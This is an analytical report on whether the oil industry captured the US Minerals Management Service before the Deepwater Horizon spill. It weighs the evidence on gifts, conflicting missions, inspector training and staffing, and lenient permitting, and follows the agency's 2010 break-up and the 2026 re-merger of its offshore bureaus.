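# Regulatory capture at the Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon spill

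## The agency, the well and the meaning of regulatory capture

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was the largest in US waters. It began at an exploratory well called Macondo, 49 miles off Louisiana, which the oil company BP was drilling on a lease from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Department of the Interior. The MMS sold companies the right to drill and regulated the safety of their drilling. Since the spill, commentators have often cited the MMS as a clear case of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public through those firms' influence.

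BP designed the well and directed the contractors who did the work. Transocean supplied the Deepwater Horizon rig and its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the well. On 20 April 2010, as the crew was finishing the job, oil and gas surged up to the rig and the gas exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the wellhead meant to seal the well if the crew lost control, failed. Eleven crew members died, the rig sank, and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for months. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up that May, put the total at more than four million barrels.

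Attention turned to the regulator within days, partly because it was already in trouble. Hogue (2010) notes in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*, a report for Congress, that investigators had found ethical lapses, conflicts of interest and weak management at the agency before the spill. On 7 May The New York Times ran a story headlined "Regulator Deferred to Oil Industry on Rig Safety". Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up on 19 May. He abolished it on 18 June, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*.

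### What the MMS did

The MMS employed roughly 1,600 people, according to *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan 2014), a study of the agency's conduct before the spill. Its headquarters were in Washington, and it had regional offices in New Orleans, Anchorage and Camarillo, California. Most of its revenue collection staff worked in Lakewood, Colorado. *Case Study* (Mulligan 2011), a teaching case on the agency, reports that about 900 employees worked in the offshore programme, two-thirds of them on the Gulf. They administered more than 40 million acres of leases on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control beyond state waters. Those leases yielded about 27 per cent of US oil production and 15 per cent of US natural gas production. The agency as a whole took in around $13 billion a year.

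The Commission's co-chairs told Congress that a single agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed, collected and distributed the revenue, conducted environmental reviews, approved plans, issued permits, inspected operations and enforced the rules (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*). Other departments oversaw some of the industry's pipelines, helicopters and supply vessels.

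A company needed several approvals before it could drill. The Interior Department set a schedule of lease sales. Before each sale, the MMS assessed the environmental effects of leasing the whole area, then auctioned the seabed in blocks. The winning bidder had to get an exploration plan approved by the MMS before it could apply for a permit to drill each well, and it had to apply again to change the work later. The MMS granted many of these later approvals under categorical exclusions, which exempt a type of action from full environmental review because officials presume that actions of that type have no significant effect.

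BP took about two years to go through these steps, according to the National Commission's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011). The company paid a little over $34 million for a nine-square-mile block in March 2008 and started drilling in October 2009. After a hurricane damaged the first rig, the Deepwater Horizon took over early in 2010. BP was still asking the MMS for permit changes on 16 April, four days before the explosion.

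### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 essay shaped the study of regulatory capture, described capture as industries acquiring regulation to keep competitors out. Critics of the MMS make a different complaint, that oil companies enjoyed too little regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this pattern corrosive capture, in which firms cut their costs by weakening the rules or their enforcement. They think it is now the more common kind.

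Their general definition covers both patterns. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it turns the law or its application away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone alleging capture therefore has three things to show:

- what the public interest required, in terms definite enough for a critic to prove wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the industry;
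- that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations fall short on the last point. An industry's gain from a policy does not prove it, because firms can also gain from official mistakes or even from good regulation. Motive does not prove it either. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would interest the police but would not be enough to convict the son. They consider capture plausible but unproven at the offshore regulators, whose staff socialised with the industry while missing the risk of a disastrous spill.

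The public interest is hard to define for MMS because federal law left the Interior Secretary to balance environmental protection against oil production. A decision to lease more seabed therefore did not by itself betray the public. Safety is a clearer basis for criticizing the agency, because MMS rules allowed some unusual drilling procedures only if they were at least as safe as the standard ones.

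The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. Their closest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated airlines, but they find the proof incomplete even there. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but reply that over-diagnosis is more common. An agency may therefore have been captured even if the evidence doesn't meet the standard.

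Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency. Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Without capture, a policy is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture of such a policy is strong if B − K − C falls below η, and weak if it does not.

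The formula measures harm to the public, not an agency's loyalties. Capture could be weak even if officials always sided with industry, as long as the rules they enforced did the public more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They write that it can call for a drastic remedy, starting again with a new structure, and mention the break-up of the MMS as an example. Salazar's decision to break up the agency does not establish that capture there was strong.

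Neither degree of capture requires a bribe. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes cultural capture, which works through shared outlook, social ties and respect for industry expertise. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. In one of Kwak's examples, officials of a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's own regulator.

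Cultural capture is difficult to prove because people have several reasons for believing what they do. It also may not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which counts a shared outlook as capture only if firms set out to create it for their own benefit and the public lost by it. An inspector who grew up among oil workers on the Gulf Coast might see drilling as they do without any company having arranged it. Kwak concedes that such influence may not be capture in the strict sense, but thinks it is still worth guarding against.

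### Four other explanations

An agency can favour an industry, or fail to restrain it, for reasons other than capture. Individual corruption is the one most easily confused with capture. Mulligan describes an MMS inspector in the Gulf who inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. He had recorded violations there on earlier visits but recorded none in the four inspections he made during the negotiations. Even if the prospect of a job made him lenient, one inspector's lapse does not amount to a consistent shift in the agency's policy. Hogue similarly distinguishes the misconduct of particular employees from conflicts built into the organisation, and observes that they may need different remedies.

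A regulator short of money may approve applications quickly and take companies at their word, just as one friendly to the industry would. The offshore programme received nearly $250 million in 1982 but less than $180 million in 2010. Over the same years, annual oil production from its Gulf leases rose from under 200 million barrels to nearly 600 million, most of it by then from much deeper water. Officials with too little money for their workload depend on companies for technical information even when they are trying to serve the public. Underfunding does not always rule out capture, though. If oil companies had lobbied Congress to keep the budget low, they would have been weakening regulation by doing so.

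Elected officials may also tell an agency to favour production. James Watt, Interior Secretary when the MMS began work, announced that he would offer nearly all of the outer continental shelf, a billion acres, for leasing within five years. Staff who hurried leases through were doing what their political superiors wanted. Moss and Carpenter summarise Carrigan as finding that special interests did put pressure on the MMS, but that voters and legislators also pushed it towards the industry and gave it aims that might conflict. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters support is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation an agency undertakes by itself. But firms can also capture legislators, so they may be behind a political instruction too.

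Officials can also make honest errors about a rare risk. Chris Oynes, who ran the Gulf office and later the whole offshore programme, told associates for years that an oil spill was "all but impossible". Weaver, writing on offshore regulation, quotes the Interior Department's acting Inspector General, Mary Kendall, on "40 years of generally accepted belief" that existing oversight was enough to keep offshore work safe. Kwak, writing on financial regulation, warns that a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was unreasonable when officials chose it, and the same applies here.

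However, officials had reason before 2010 to question how well American oversight was working. Weaver reports that between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked in US offshore oil and gas were more than four times as high as in European waters. These figures did not predict Macondo, since deaths at work are a different hazard from blowouts. Long experience without a major spill could explain why officials remained confident, as could cultural capture.

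### How far the regulator caused the blowout

Proof that the industry had captured the MMS would not show that capture caused the blowout. The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and called a failure of industry management "the clear root cause". The companies used a flawed cement mixture and removed heavy drilling mud that would have helped hold back the oil and gas. Their staff also misread a negative-pressure test and wrongly concluded that the cement was holding.

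The Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo when a safer course was available. Company staff made all nine, and MMS approved one, according to the list. In that case, BP wanted to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000. An MMS official spoke to the company and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The Commission could not tell what, if anything, he had done to check that the deeper plug would be as safe.

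The Commission also found federal oversight inadequate because of gaps in the rules. No regulation required a negative-pressure test or specified how to conduct one, and none set detailed requirements for testing the cement. The Commission attributed these gaps partly to industry, members of Congress and several administrations, which had resisted or failed to support tighter rules and the money to enforce them. A charge of capture depends on industry's share of that resistance, but the Commission named the three groups together without dividing the responsibility among them.

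Officials disagreed about how much the government was to blame. When the Commission released its recommendations, Graham said that "our government let it happen", KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) reported. A separate federal investigation, run jointly by the Coast Guard and the successor to the MMS, laid nearly all the blame on the companies. Michael Bromwich, who had led that successor agency, told a congressional hearing that the disaster was not a governmental failure, according to a summary by the American Geosciences Institute. The successor agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion. At the same hearing, Representative Dan Boren challenged the investigation's report, saying he had emails to prove that a government official had received the questions before testifying. An investigator answered that witnesses had learned only the topics of the questions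 in advance.

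## Revenue, gifts and safety in one agency

Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982 because the government was failing to collect what oil companies owed it. Companies that produced oil or gas from federal land or seabed owed a royalty, a share of what they produced. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected these royalties through 11 regional offices that worked separately. An independent panel, the Linowes Commission, accused the Survey of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some companies were taking oil from the fields without declaring it. The panel recommended a new agency with finance professionals and a central accounting system, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, a study of how the MMS began and ended.

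Watt gave the new agency the offshore programme as well. The Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had shared that work, and the House Appropriations Committee blamed the split for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Few people at the time worried about combining leasing, safety and revenue. More complained that Watt should have added onshore leasing too.

The MMS collected over $11.4 billion from more than 67,000 onshore and offshore leases in fiscal year 2007, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Minerals Management Service Royalty-in-Kind Oil Sales Process* (2008). Companies paid the agency to win a lease, paid rent on it, and then typically owed a sixth or an eighth of whatever they produced.

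### The argument from conflicting missions

After the spill, many critics traced the agency's failures to this combination of jobs. Jaffe and Olinger (2010), writing in The Denver Post, described an agency torn from its creation between regulating the industry and befriending it. The law professor Peter Honigsberg made the same diagnosis, as the title of his article shows (Honigsberg, 2011, *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*). The argument has four steps:

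1. One agency had to raise money from offshore oil and also keep the drilling safe.
2. Revenue was easy to measure, and politicians rewarded it. Safety was harder to see, since a year without a blowout could reflect good regulation or good luck.
3. Careful regulation could delay drilling or make it more expensive, and so hold back revenue.
4. Officials who had to choose between the two goals therefore favoured revenue, and safety suffered.

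The National Commission accepted much of this. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, it wrote that the MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that combining leasing with safety had also led to "internal tensions and a confusion of goals".

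None of the four steps requires an oil company to do anything. If officials hurried approvals because they wanted revenue, the fault would lie in the agency's design rather than in capture. Revenue officials and oil companies also had opposite interests in how much the companies paid. But the Commission thought the two explanations were linked, because the confusion of goals had made the agency "more susceptible to outside pressures".

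### Gifts in the royalty office

Most of the misconduct that made the MMS notorious took place on the revenue side, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) points out. It centred on the royalty-in-kind programme in Lakewood, Colorado. Companies usually paid royalties in cash, but under this programme the MMS took its share as oil or gas, often at the platform, and sold it. The programme had 50 to 65 staff and sold over $4 billion of oil and gas in the 2006 fiscal year. The industry liked the arrangement, partly because it avoided disputes and audits over the oil's value.

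In September 2008 the department's Inspector General, Earl Devaney, sent Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne the results of three investigations that had taken more than two years and cost nearly $5.3 million (Devaney, *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees*).

One investigation found that 19 employees, about a third of the programme's staff, had accepted gifts between 2002 and 2006 from companies they did official business with. Federal rules allowed gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from any one source, and eight of the 19 exceeded those limits. Between them, two employees who marketed the oil and gas took gifts from four companies on at least 135 occasions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. oil agency scandal unfolds* named Chevron, Shell, Hess and Gary Williams Energy as companies that gave gifts.

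The gifts were frequent but mostly small. Investigators looked closely at nine employees and documented a total of less than $7,000 in gifts, much of it meals, drinks and outings. They also found that a handful of staff had used cocaine or marijuana, and that two had brief sexual relationships with industry contacts but kept working on matters involving those contacts' companies.

Many staff defended the socialising as part of the job. They told investigators they needed to gather "market intelligence", and one said the programme's goal was to be "part of industry". In 2006 a group of them began work on separate ethics guidance for the programme. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008) quotes an industry representative who doubted that the events served any business purpose: "It was about the skiing." Representatives of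 one major oil company said that Department of Energy officials routinely turned down such offers.

The second investigation concerned the programme's director, Gregory Smith. The consulting firm Geomatrix paid him $30,075 for 401 hours of work in 2002 and 2003, while he was deputy director. Smith described the work to the MMS as largely technical advice. The firm's president said he had hired Smith to use his contacts to introduce Geomatrix to oil and gas companies, most of which did business with Smith's programme (Interior Department Office of Inspector General, 2008, *Investigative Report of Gregory W. Smith*). Smith also accepted almost $1,000 in gifts from the industry, had sex with two subordinates and suggested to other employees that they lie to investigators. He retired in 2007, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

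The third investigation dealt with consulting contracts. Jimmy Mayberry, an assistant to Lucy Querques Denett, who headed the revenue division, drafted the work description for a contract before he retired. Denett then helped evaluate the bids, and Mayberry's new company won. Milton Dial, another senior official, helped supervise the contract, then retired and joined the company six months later. Mayberry and Dial each pleaded guilty to a felony. Prosecutors declined to charge Denett, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2008).

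Devaney recommended disciplinary action, a ban on all industry gifts to the programme's staff, a code of conduct and closer supervision. The programme's director had reported to Denett, some 1,500 miles away in Washington, instead of to the local senior manager. Devaney told Congress that month that most of the programme's employees had taken no part in the misconduct, and that it did not implicate the MMS as a whole (Devaney, 2008, *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*).

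A separate evaluation came closer to showing that companies benefited from the relationship. Auditors examined 718 packages of oil that the programme had sold between 2001 and 2006. Staff had changed the terms of 121 of them, and only three of the changes favoured the government. The auditors estimated that the others cost the government about $4.4 million, a small sum for a programme of this size. They blamed weak procedures and a lack of clear criteria. Company representatives denied buying favours.

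The Lakewood employees sold oil and did not inspect rigs, write drilling rules or approve wells, so their conduct is not evidence that gifts weakened safety regulation. It also does not fit well with the argument from conflicting missions, which predicts officials too eager for revenue, because these officials were supposed to get a fair price but changed the terms in the buyers' favour. Their wish to belong to the industry resembles cultural capture, but it arose in an office that traded with oil companies.

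### Gifts among the inspectors

The Lake Charles district office in Louisiana is more relevant to safety because its staff inspected offshore platforms. Acting Inspector General Mary Kendall released a report on the office in May 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf (Kendall, 2010, *Investigative Report*). Her investigators had finished the report on 31 March, three weeks before the blowout, and it did not concern BP's well.

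Investigators found that inspectors had commonly accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and places in shooting contests from companies they inspected. One inspector admitted to attending 12 events at companies' expense. Two others flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with an offshore contractor's manager. All Gulf staff had received annual ethics training.

One email suggests that these relationships affected enforcement. In 2006 a ConocoPhillips employee asked an inspector, apparently in jest, whether he took bribes. The inspector replied that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". When investigators asked, he denied ever neglecting his duties in return for a gift. If he meant what he wrote, the word "anyway" implies that he would have spared his friends without the gifts, which is closer to cultural capture than to bribery.

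Other evidence of lax enforcement was weaker. A source alleged that inspectors let company staff fill in inspection forms, but investigators checked 556 files and could not establish any fraud. One inspector recorded four clean inspections of a company while negotiating for a job there, but these prove little. His 47 earlier inspections of the company produced 16 citations, or about one for every three visits. At that rate, chance alone would produce four clean inspections in a row about a quarter of the time.

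A case in New Orleans was closer to an exchange of favours. Don Howard, a regional supervisor, accepted trips, meals and other gifts worth about $6,678 from the drilling contractor Rowan. Afterwards, apparently at Rowan's request, he improperly issued a letter directing the company to salvage a rig that had sunk in a hurricane. The letter appeared to be important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance, but there is no sign that it relaxed a safety requirement. Howard's superior, Chris Oynes, had reported him for going on hunting trips with people in the industry. The MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the gifts.

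Howard's dismissal seems to have frightened his colleagues. Several inspectors said they stopped accepting invitations, and investigators concluded that gift-taking had fallen drastically. Kendall told Salazar that all the conduct in the Lake Charles report came before 2007. That is broadly true of the gifts, but the job negotiations took place in 2008. One inspector also admitted to using crystal methamphetamine in February 2009 and said he might have been under its influence at work the next day. Salazar had introduced new ethics rules in 2009, and he asked Kendall to find out whether violations had continued after that (Interior Department, 2010, *Salazar*).

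The Lake Charles findings show that some safety staff were too close to the companies they inspected, mostly several years before the Macondo blowout, but not that gifts influenced the agency's rules or its decisions about BP's well.

### Carrigan's case against the standard reading

Christopher Carrigan, who has made the fullest case against the usual account of the agency, argues that critics exaggerate the conflict between revenue and safety. Watt's design kept the two apart. Tax and business specialists collected the money in Colorado, while engineers, scientists and inspectors ran the offshore programme mainly from Louisiana. The two groups had trouble even sharing production data. Carrigan suggests that if either mission hindered the other, it was regulation that hindered revenue collection.

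He finds a better explanation in the national policy the agency had to carry out. From 1995 to 2009, every law Congress passed on the subject was mainly meant to encourage offshore exploration or collect more revenue. A 2006 law directed the MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. President George W. Bush opened more of the seabed to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced a further expansion weeks before the blowout.

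Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which MMS officials testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 only one did, and it was mostly about drilling on land. The public also came to favor economic growth over the environment. In 1990, Americans told Gallup pollsters by almost four to one that they would put the environment first. By early 2010, those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points.

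This evidence only partly weakens the first step of the argument. The MMS did separate revenue from safety, but it combined leasing and safety in what Carrigan himself calls "one tightly knit program". Officials in that program had to both promote drilling and police it, even if they never handled a royalty payment, and Carrigan's point about Colorado does not address that conflict.

The second step of the argument still holds, and Carrigan's findings support it. Congress paid far more attention to revenue than to safety, and the agency's budget also favoured revenue. However, politicians sometimes favoured production over revenue. The Deep Water Royalty Relief Act of 1995 waived royalties on many new deepwater leases to encourage drilling. An agency that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to welcome the waiver.

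Events after the spill support the third step. A moratorium and then new safety requirements delayed new deepwater drilling until the end of February 2011. But a serious accident caused that delay, so an agency concerned with its long-term revenue would have had good reason to prevent one.

Carrigan argues that if revenue had been undermining regulation, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. His own count of hearings weakens this argument, because it shows that Congress had almost stopped asking about offshore regulation. The lack of questions could mean either that the system was working or that nobody was checking.

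Public support for drilling also does not settle whether the industry captured the agency, because people who wanted more oil did not necessarily want weaker checks on wells. Carrigan accepts that oil companies backed the expansion, though he does not treat them as its only source. The Gallup question was about growth and the environment in general.

Carrigan found that federal agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, according to The Regulatory Review. In a later book, he argues that combining these duties can still be the better choice in some cases, because separate agencies find it harder to coordinate (Carrigan, 2017).

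### Splitting the agency and rejoining it

When Salazar ordered the MMS broken up in May 2010, he said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Revenue collection moved to a new office that October. Leasing and safety took another year to separate, because the same staff and processes had served both.

| Function | 1982–2010 | From October 2011 | Under the July 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
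| Revenue | MMS, revenue division | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Leasing | MMS, offshore programme | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Safety | MMS, offshore programme | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |

Norway and Britain had separated leasing from safety before the spill. In the United States, none of the pre-spill bills Carrigan found to reorganise the MMS would have broken it up, and the most ambitious would have made it larger. He considers the split after the spill largely symbolic, because the revenue division already worked on its own and the two offshore bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system. One official expected their staff to go on settling matters by walking down the hall.

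Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, thought the one real change was that the head of the safety bureau now attended the department's regular leadership meetings. Previously, offshore safety had come up mainly after accidents. He told Northey and Stevenson that a combined agency could give safety the same prominence if its leaders wanted to.

The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would merge the two offshore bureaus, and Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. In the department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argues that the split had duplicated management, computing and support staff. He keeps revenue collection in its own office, expressly to avoid conflicts of interest. He sees no similar need to separate leasing from safety because, he says, reviews of the disaster found that its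 root causes were mainly company failures, "not organizational deficiencies" in the MMS.

The first half of that claim matches the National Commission's finding on the immediate causes. The second half leaves out the Commission's view that the agency's structure had weakened its oversight, which is why the Commission called for safety to be independent of leasing. The two findings are compatible, since part of a regulator's job is to catch companies' mistakes. Richard Lazarus, the Commission's former executive director, called the merger a "stunning reversal" of the Commission's recommendations (Stevenson, 2026, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*).

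Burgum's order also keeps the less important of the two separations, the one between revenue and safety. Even under the MMS, revenue staff had worked far from safety staff, while leasing staff had worked beside them. A conflict between promoting and restraining drilling was most likely to affect decisions where leasing and safety staff worked together.

Other critics fear a return to the old agency. The environmental group NRDC warned of renewed regulatory capture (NRDC, *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Senator Ed Markey objected to having a single agency collect royalties, issue permits and oversee safety, although the order does not return royalty collection to the merged agency. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to examine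 whether the merger would weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

Supporters of the merger expect quicker and better-informed decisions. Senator John Cornyn argued that officials who sell leases should be considering safety anyway. Stevenson reports that the industry has long preferred a single agency, but James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for the industry, denied that oil companies had pushed for the merger.

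Burgum's order promised that the safety reforms adopted since the spill would remain in force. On 3 August, less than four weeks later, the department used the new agency to propose looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). The timing gave critics a reason for concern. But the merger may have had little to do with the proposal, because the Trump administration had tried to relax the Arctic requirements once before (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*), when leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus.

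## Inspectors, expertise and rules drawn from the industry

MMS recruited its inspectors mostly from the industry, sent them to industry-run classes and had too few experts to review the industry's technical standards. This routine dependence on the companies affected more of the agency than gifts did, since only some staff took them.

*A New Horizon* (2010), an evaluation by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of this. Salazar requested it three weeks after the spill began. Investigators and department staff interviewed more than 140 employees, reviewed over 2,000 documents and sent online surveys to nearly 400 people. Of the 199 inspection and enforcement staff surveyed, 126 responded.

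The evaluators were looking for deficiencies, and they had nine weeks to gather evidence. Employees answered the survey in June and July 2010, as Salazar was abolishing their agency. The inspectors' results also come from very few people, because the MMS had only 61 inspectors nationwide. Still, over 60 per cent of respondents thought the inspection and enforcement programme was working effectively, so they were not uniformly hostile.

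### Too few inspectors

Fifty-five of the 61 inspectors worked in the Gulf of Mexico, which had about 3,100 production facilities and 100 drilling rigs. The MMS had 55 inspectors in total in 1985 and 58 in 2006, according to *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Meanwhile, the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009.

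The inspectors' workload did not grow nearly as fast as those figures suggest. In the decade before the spill, the number of production facilities in the Gulf fell slightly and the number of drilling rigs halved. The share of rigs in deep water rose from 19 to 37 per cent, but that works out at just under 40 rigs in both 2000 and 2009. But the work became harder, because inspectors had to fly further and understand more complicated equipment.

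The MMS coped partly by inspecting less. Federal law required yearly visits to every facility. From 2008, two district offices visited "low-risk" facilities, mostly those with low production, only every other year. The companies were supposed to inspect these facilities themselves in the years between, but the MMS never required them to send in the results. Three offices also began testing a sample of safety devices instead of all of them.

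In February 2010 the department asked Congress for $900,000 to hire six more inspectors, which suggests that its leaders did not want weak inspection. Yet the agency's own staffing plan listed contracting, personnel and computer specialists as "mission-critical" but not inspectors, a choice that a tight budget does not explain.

### Learning the job from the industry

The MMS had no formal training or certification programme for inspectors. New recruits learned from experienced colleagues for between two months and two and a half years before working alone. Only 39 per cent of the inspectors surveyed thought they had received enough training. Some said they relied on company representatives to explain the technology on a platform. Some worried that industry classes taught them how companies "want it, instead of how it should be".

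The Bureau of Land Management, another Interior Department agency, already had a certification programme for its oil and gas inspectors. It combined classroom teaching with practical work, ended in an examination and could take more than a year. One offshore inspector who completed it reported learning more in that year than in nine with the MMS.

Since the MMS could not train beginners properly, it looked for people with experience, usually in the oil and gas industry. It struggled to compete for them because companies paid more and inspectors could not be promoted beyond the district office. Managers had also excluded inspectors from a scheme that helped repay student loans, because they considered the job easy to fill.

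Former oil workers know how a platform runs and may notice what others would miss. They may also know the people they are inspecting. One inspector landed on a platform and found that the company had flown in his brother, who worked for it elsewhere, to act as compliance officer. The inspector refused to inspect the platform with his brother, and the company supplied someone else.

Some companies pressured inspectors directly. Platform workers told them that someone would lose a bonus or a job over a citation. One new inspector issued several citations on their first day offshore, according to the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). The company had phoned to complain of "rude and unprofessional behavior" before the inspector got back to the office. Inspectors who wrote many citations reported such pressure, while those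 who wrote few did not. A third of the inspectors surveyed thought their district managers gave them too little support.

This pressure is better evidence of capture than the recruitment, because companies were deliberately trying to weaken enforcement. It is less clear whether they succeeded. In 2009, 15 per cent of inspections by the Lake Charles office, where inspectors had earlier taken gifts, led to at least one citation. That was the lowest rate in the Gulf, but three of the other four offices were only two or three percentage points higher. The fourth, Lake Jackson in Texas, was at 38 per cent. Its inspectors may have been stricter or visited platforms in worse condition.

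### Citations and penalties

An inspector who found a violation issued an incident of noncompliance (INC), a written citation that told the company to correct the problem. Most carried no fine. In 2009, the MMS issued 2,298 INCs, referred 87 for a civil penalty and collected a total of $919,000 in 20 cases. That was about what a company might spend running one large Gulf facility for a day. "INCs don't carry any penalty other than shame," one survey respondent wrote. One company had received 1,171 citations in five years.

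The law capped fines at $35,000 per violation per day, so the MMS could not have made them much larger. It could, however, shut down equipment or a whole facility until the company fixed the fault, which usually cost the company far more. Of the citations issued in 2009, 1,030 were eligible for a facility shutdown, and the MMS ordered 121. The evaluators did not establish how many of the others warranted a shutdown.

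The agency also rarely checked that companies had corrected their violations. It documented only 50 follow-up inspections in 2009, and its database had no correction date for 48 per cent of citations.

### The Gulf and the Pacific

The MMS also inspected platforms in its Pacific region, which it ran from California. The two regions were under the same agency and federal law, so comparing them gives a rough test of the explanations for weak oversight.

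| 2009–10 | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Production and processing facilities | about 3,100 | 23 |
| Facilities per inspector | about 56 | 4.6 |
| Drilling and production inspections per inspector | about 70 | about 41 |
| Unannounced inspections | under 3% | 92% |
| Inspections by one person working alone | 41% | 86% |

The evaluators rounded the Pacific ratio up to five facilities per inspector. By the exact figures, each Gulf inspector covered about 12 times as many facilities as a Pacific inspector but carried out less than twice as many drilling and production inspections. With fewer facilities to cover, Pacific staff inspected each one more often, making about eight production inspections per facility in 2009, compared with about one in the Gulf.

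The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Regulatory Reform* (2012) criticised the MMS for distributing its limited resources unevenly, but redistributing them would have changed little. Moving all five Pacific inspectors to the Gulf would still have left each inspector there with about 52 facilities to cover. Matching the Pacific ratio in the Gulf would have taken more than 670 inspectors, and the entire offshore programme employed only about 900 people.

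Understaffing therefore explains why the Gulf's platforms received fewer visits. It explains less well why so few of those visits were unannounced, since an unannounced inspection needs no more inspectors than an announced one. Staffing may still have had an indirect effect. The Pacific region made a shorter, unannounced visit to each facility every other month in addition to the required annual inspection, so most of its inspections would have been unannounced even if the annual ones were not. The Gulf had few inspectors to spare for extra visits, but it could have made more of its annual inspections without warning.

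The agency had to give notice in some cases. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' warning at certain facilities, and helicopter pilots had to call before landing. But the Gulf office also told inspectors to give other facilities 20 minutes' notice and then a further five-minute warning. MMS documents, including one from 2007, mention special notification arrangements with particular companies. These look more like favours, although the evaluators did not establish who asked for them or why. Offices also defined "unannounced" differently, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

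The Pacific region had only six producing companies, while the Gulf had about 100 and far more drilling. Pacific inspectors had laptops and a manual for their programme, while those in the Gulf filled in paper forms. However, the Gulf sent inspectors out in pairs more often, and most inspectors thought that a partner made it harder for a company to talk them out of a citation.

National politics and a shared belief that offshore drilling was safe affected the whole agency, so they cannot alone explain these differences. Cultural capture in the Gulf could explain some of them, since so many people there had worked in the industry or had relatives in it. However, the evaluation does not give the number of inspectors in either region who came from the industry, or show whether the Pacific's more frequent inspections made its platforms safer.

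### Permission to depart from the rules

Engineers in the district offices decided whether companies could drill and whether they could change their plans. A company that wanted to deviate from the regulations had to request a departure and justify it. The Gulf region approved 3,370 drilling permits between 2005 and 2010, and one in five included at least one departure. The evaluators found that engineers had approved some applications that lacked the required justification.

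Several of these departures concerned the blind shear ram, the part of a blowout preventer that cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. Regulations required crews to test it every seven days, which delayed work because they often had to move the drill pipe out of the way first. The MMS approved multiple requests from companies to test it every 14 days instead, so a fault could go unnoticed for twice as long. The evaluators could not tell whether the companies needed the extra time or merely found it convenient.

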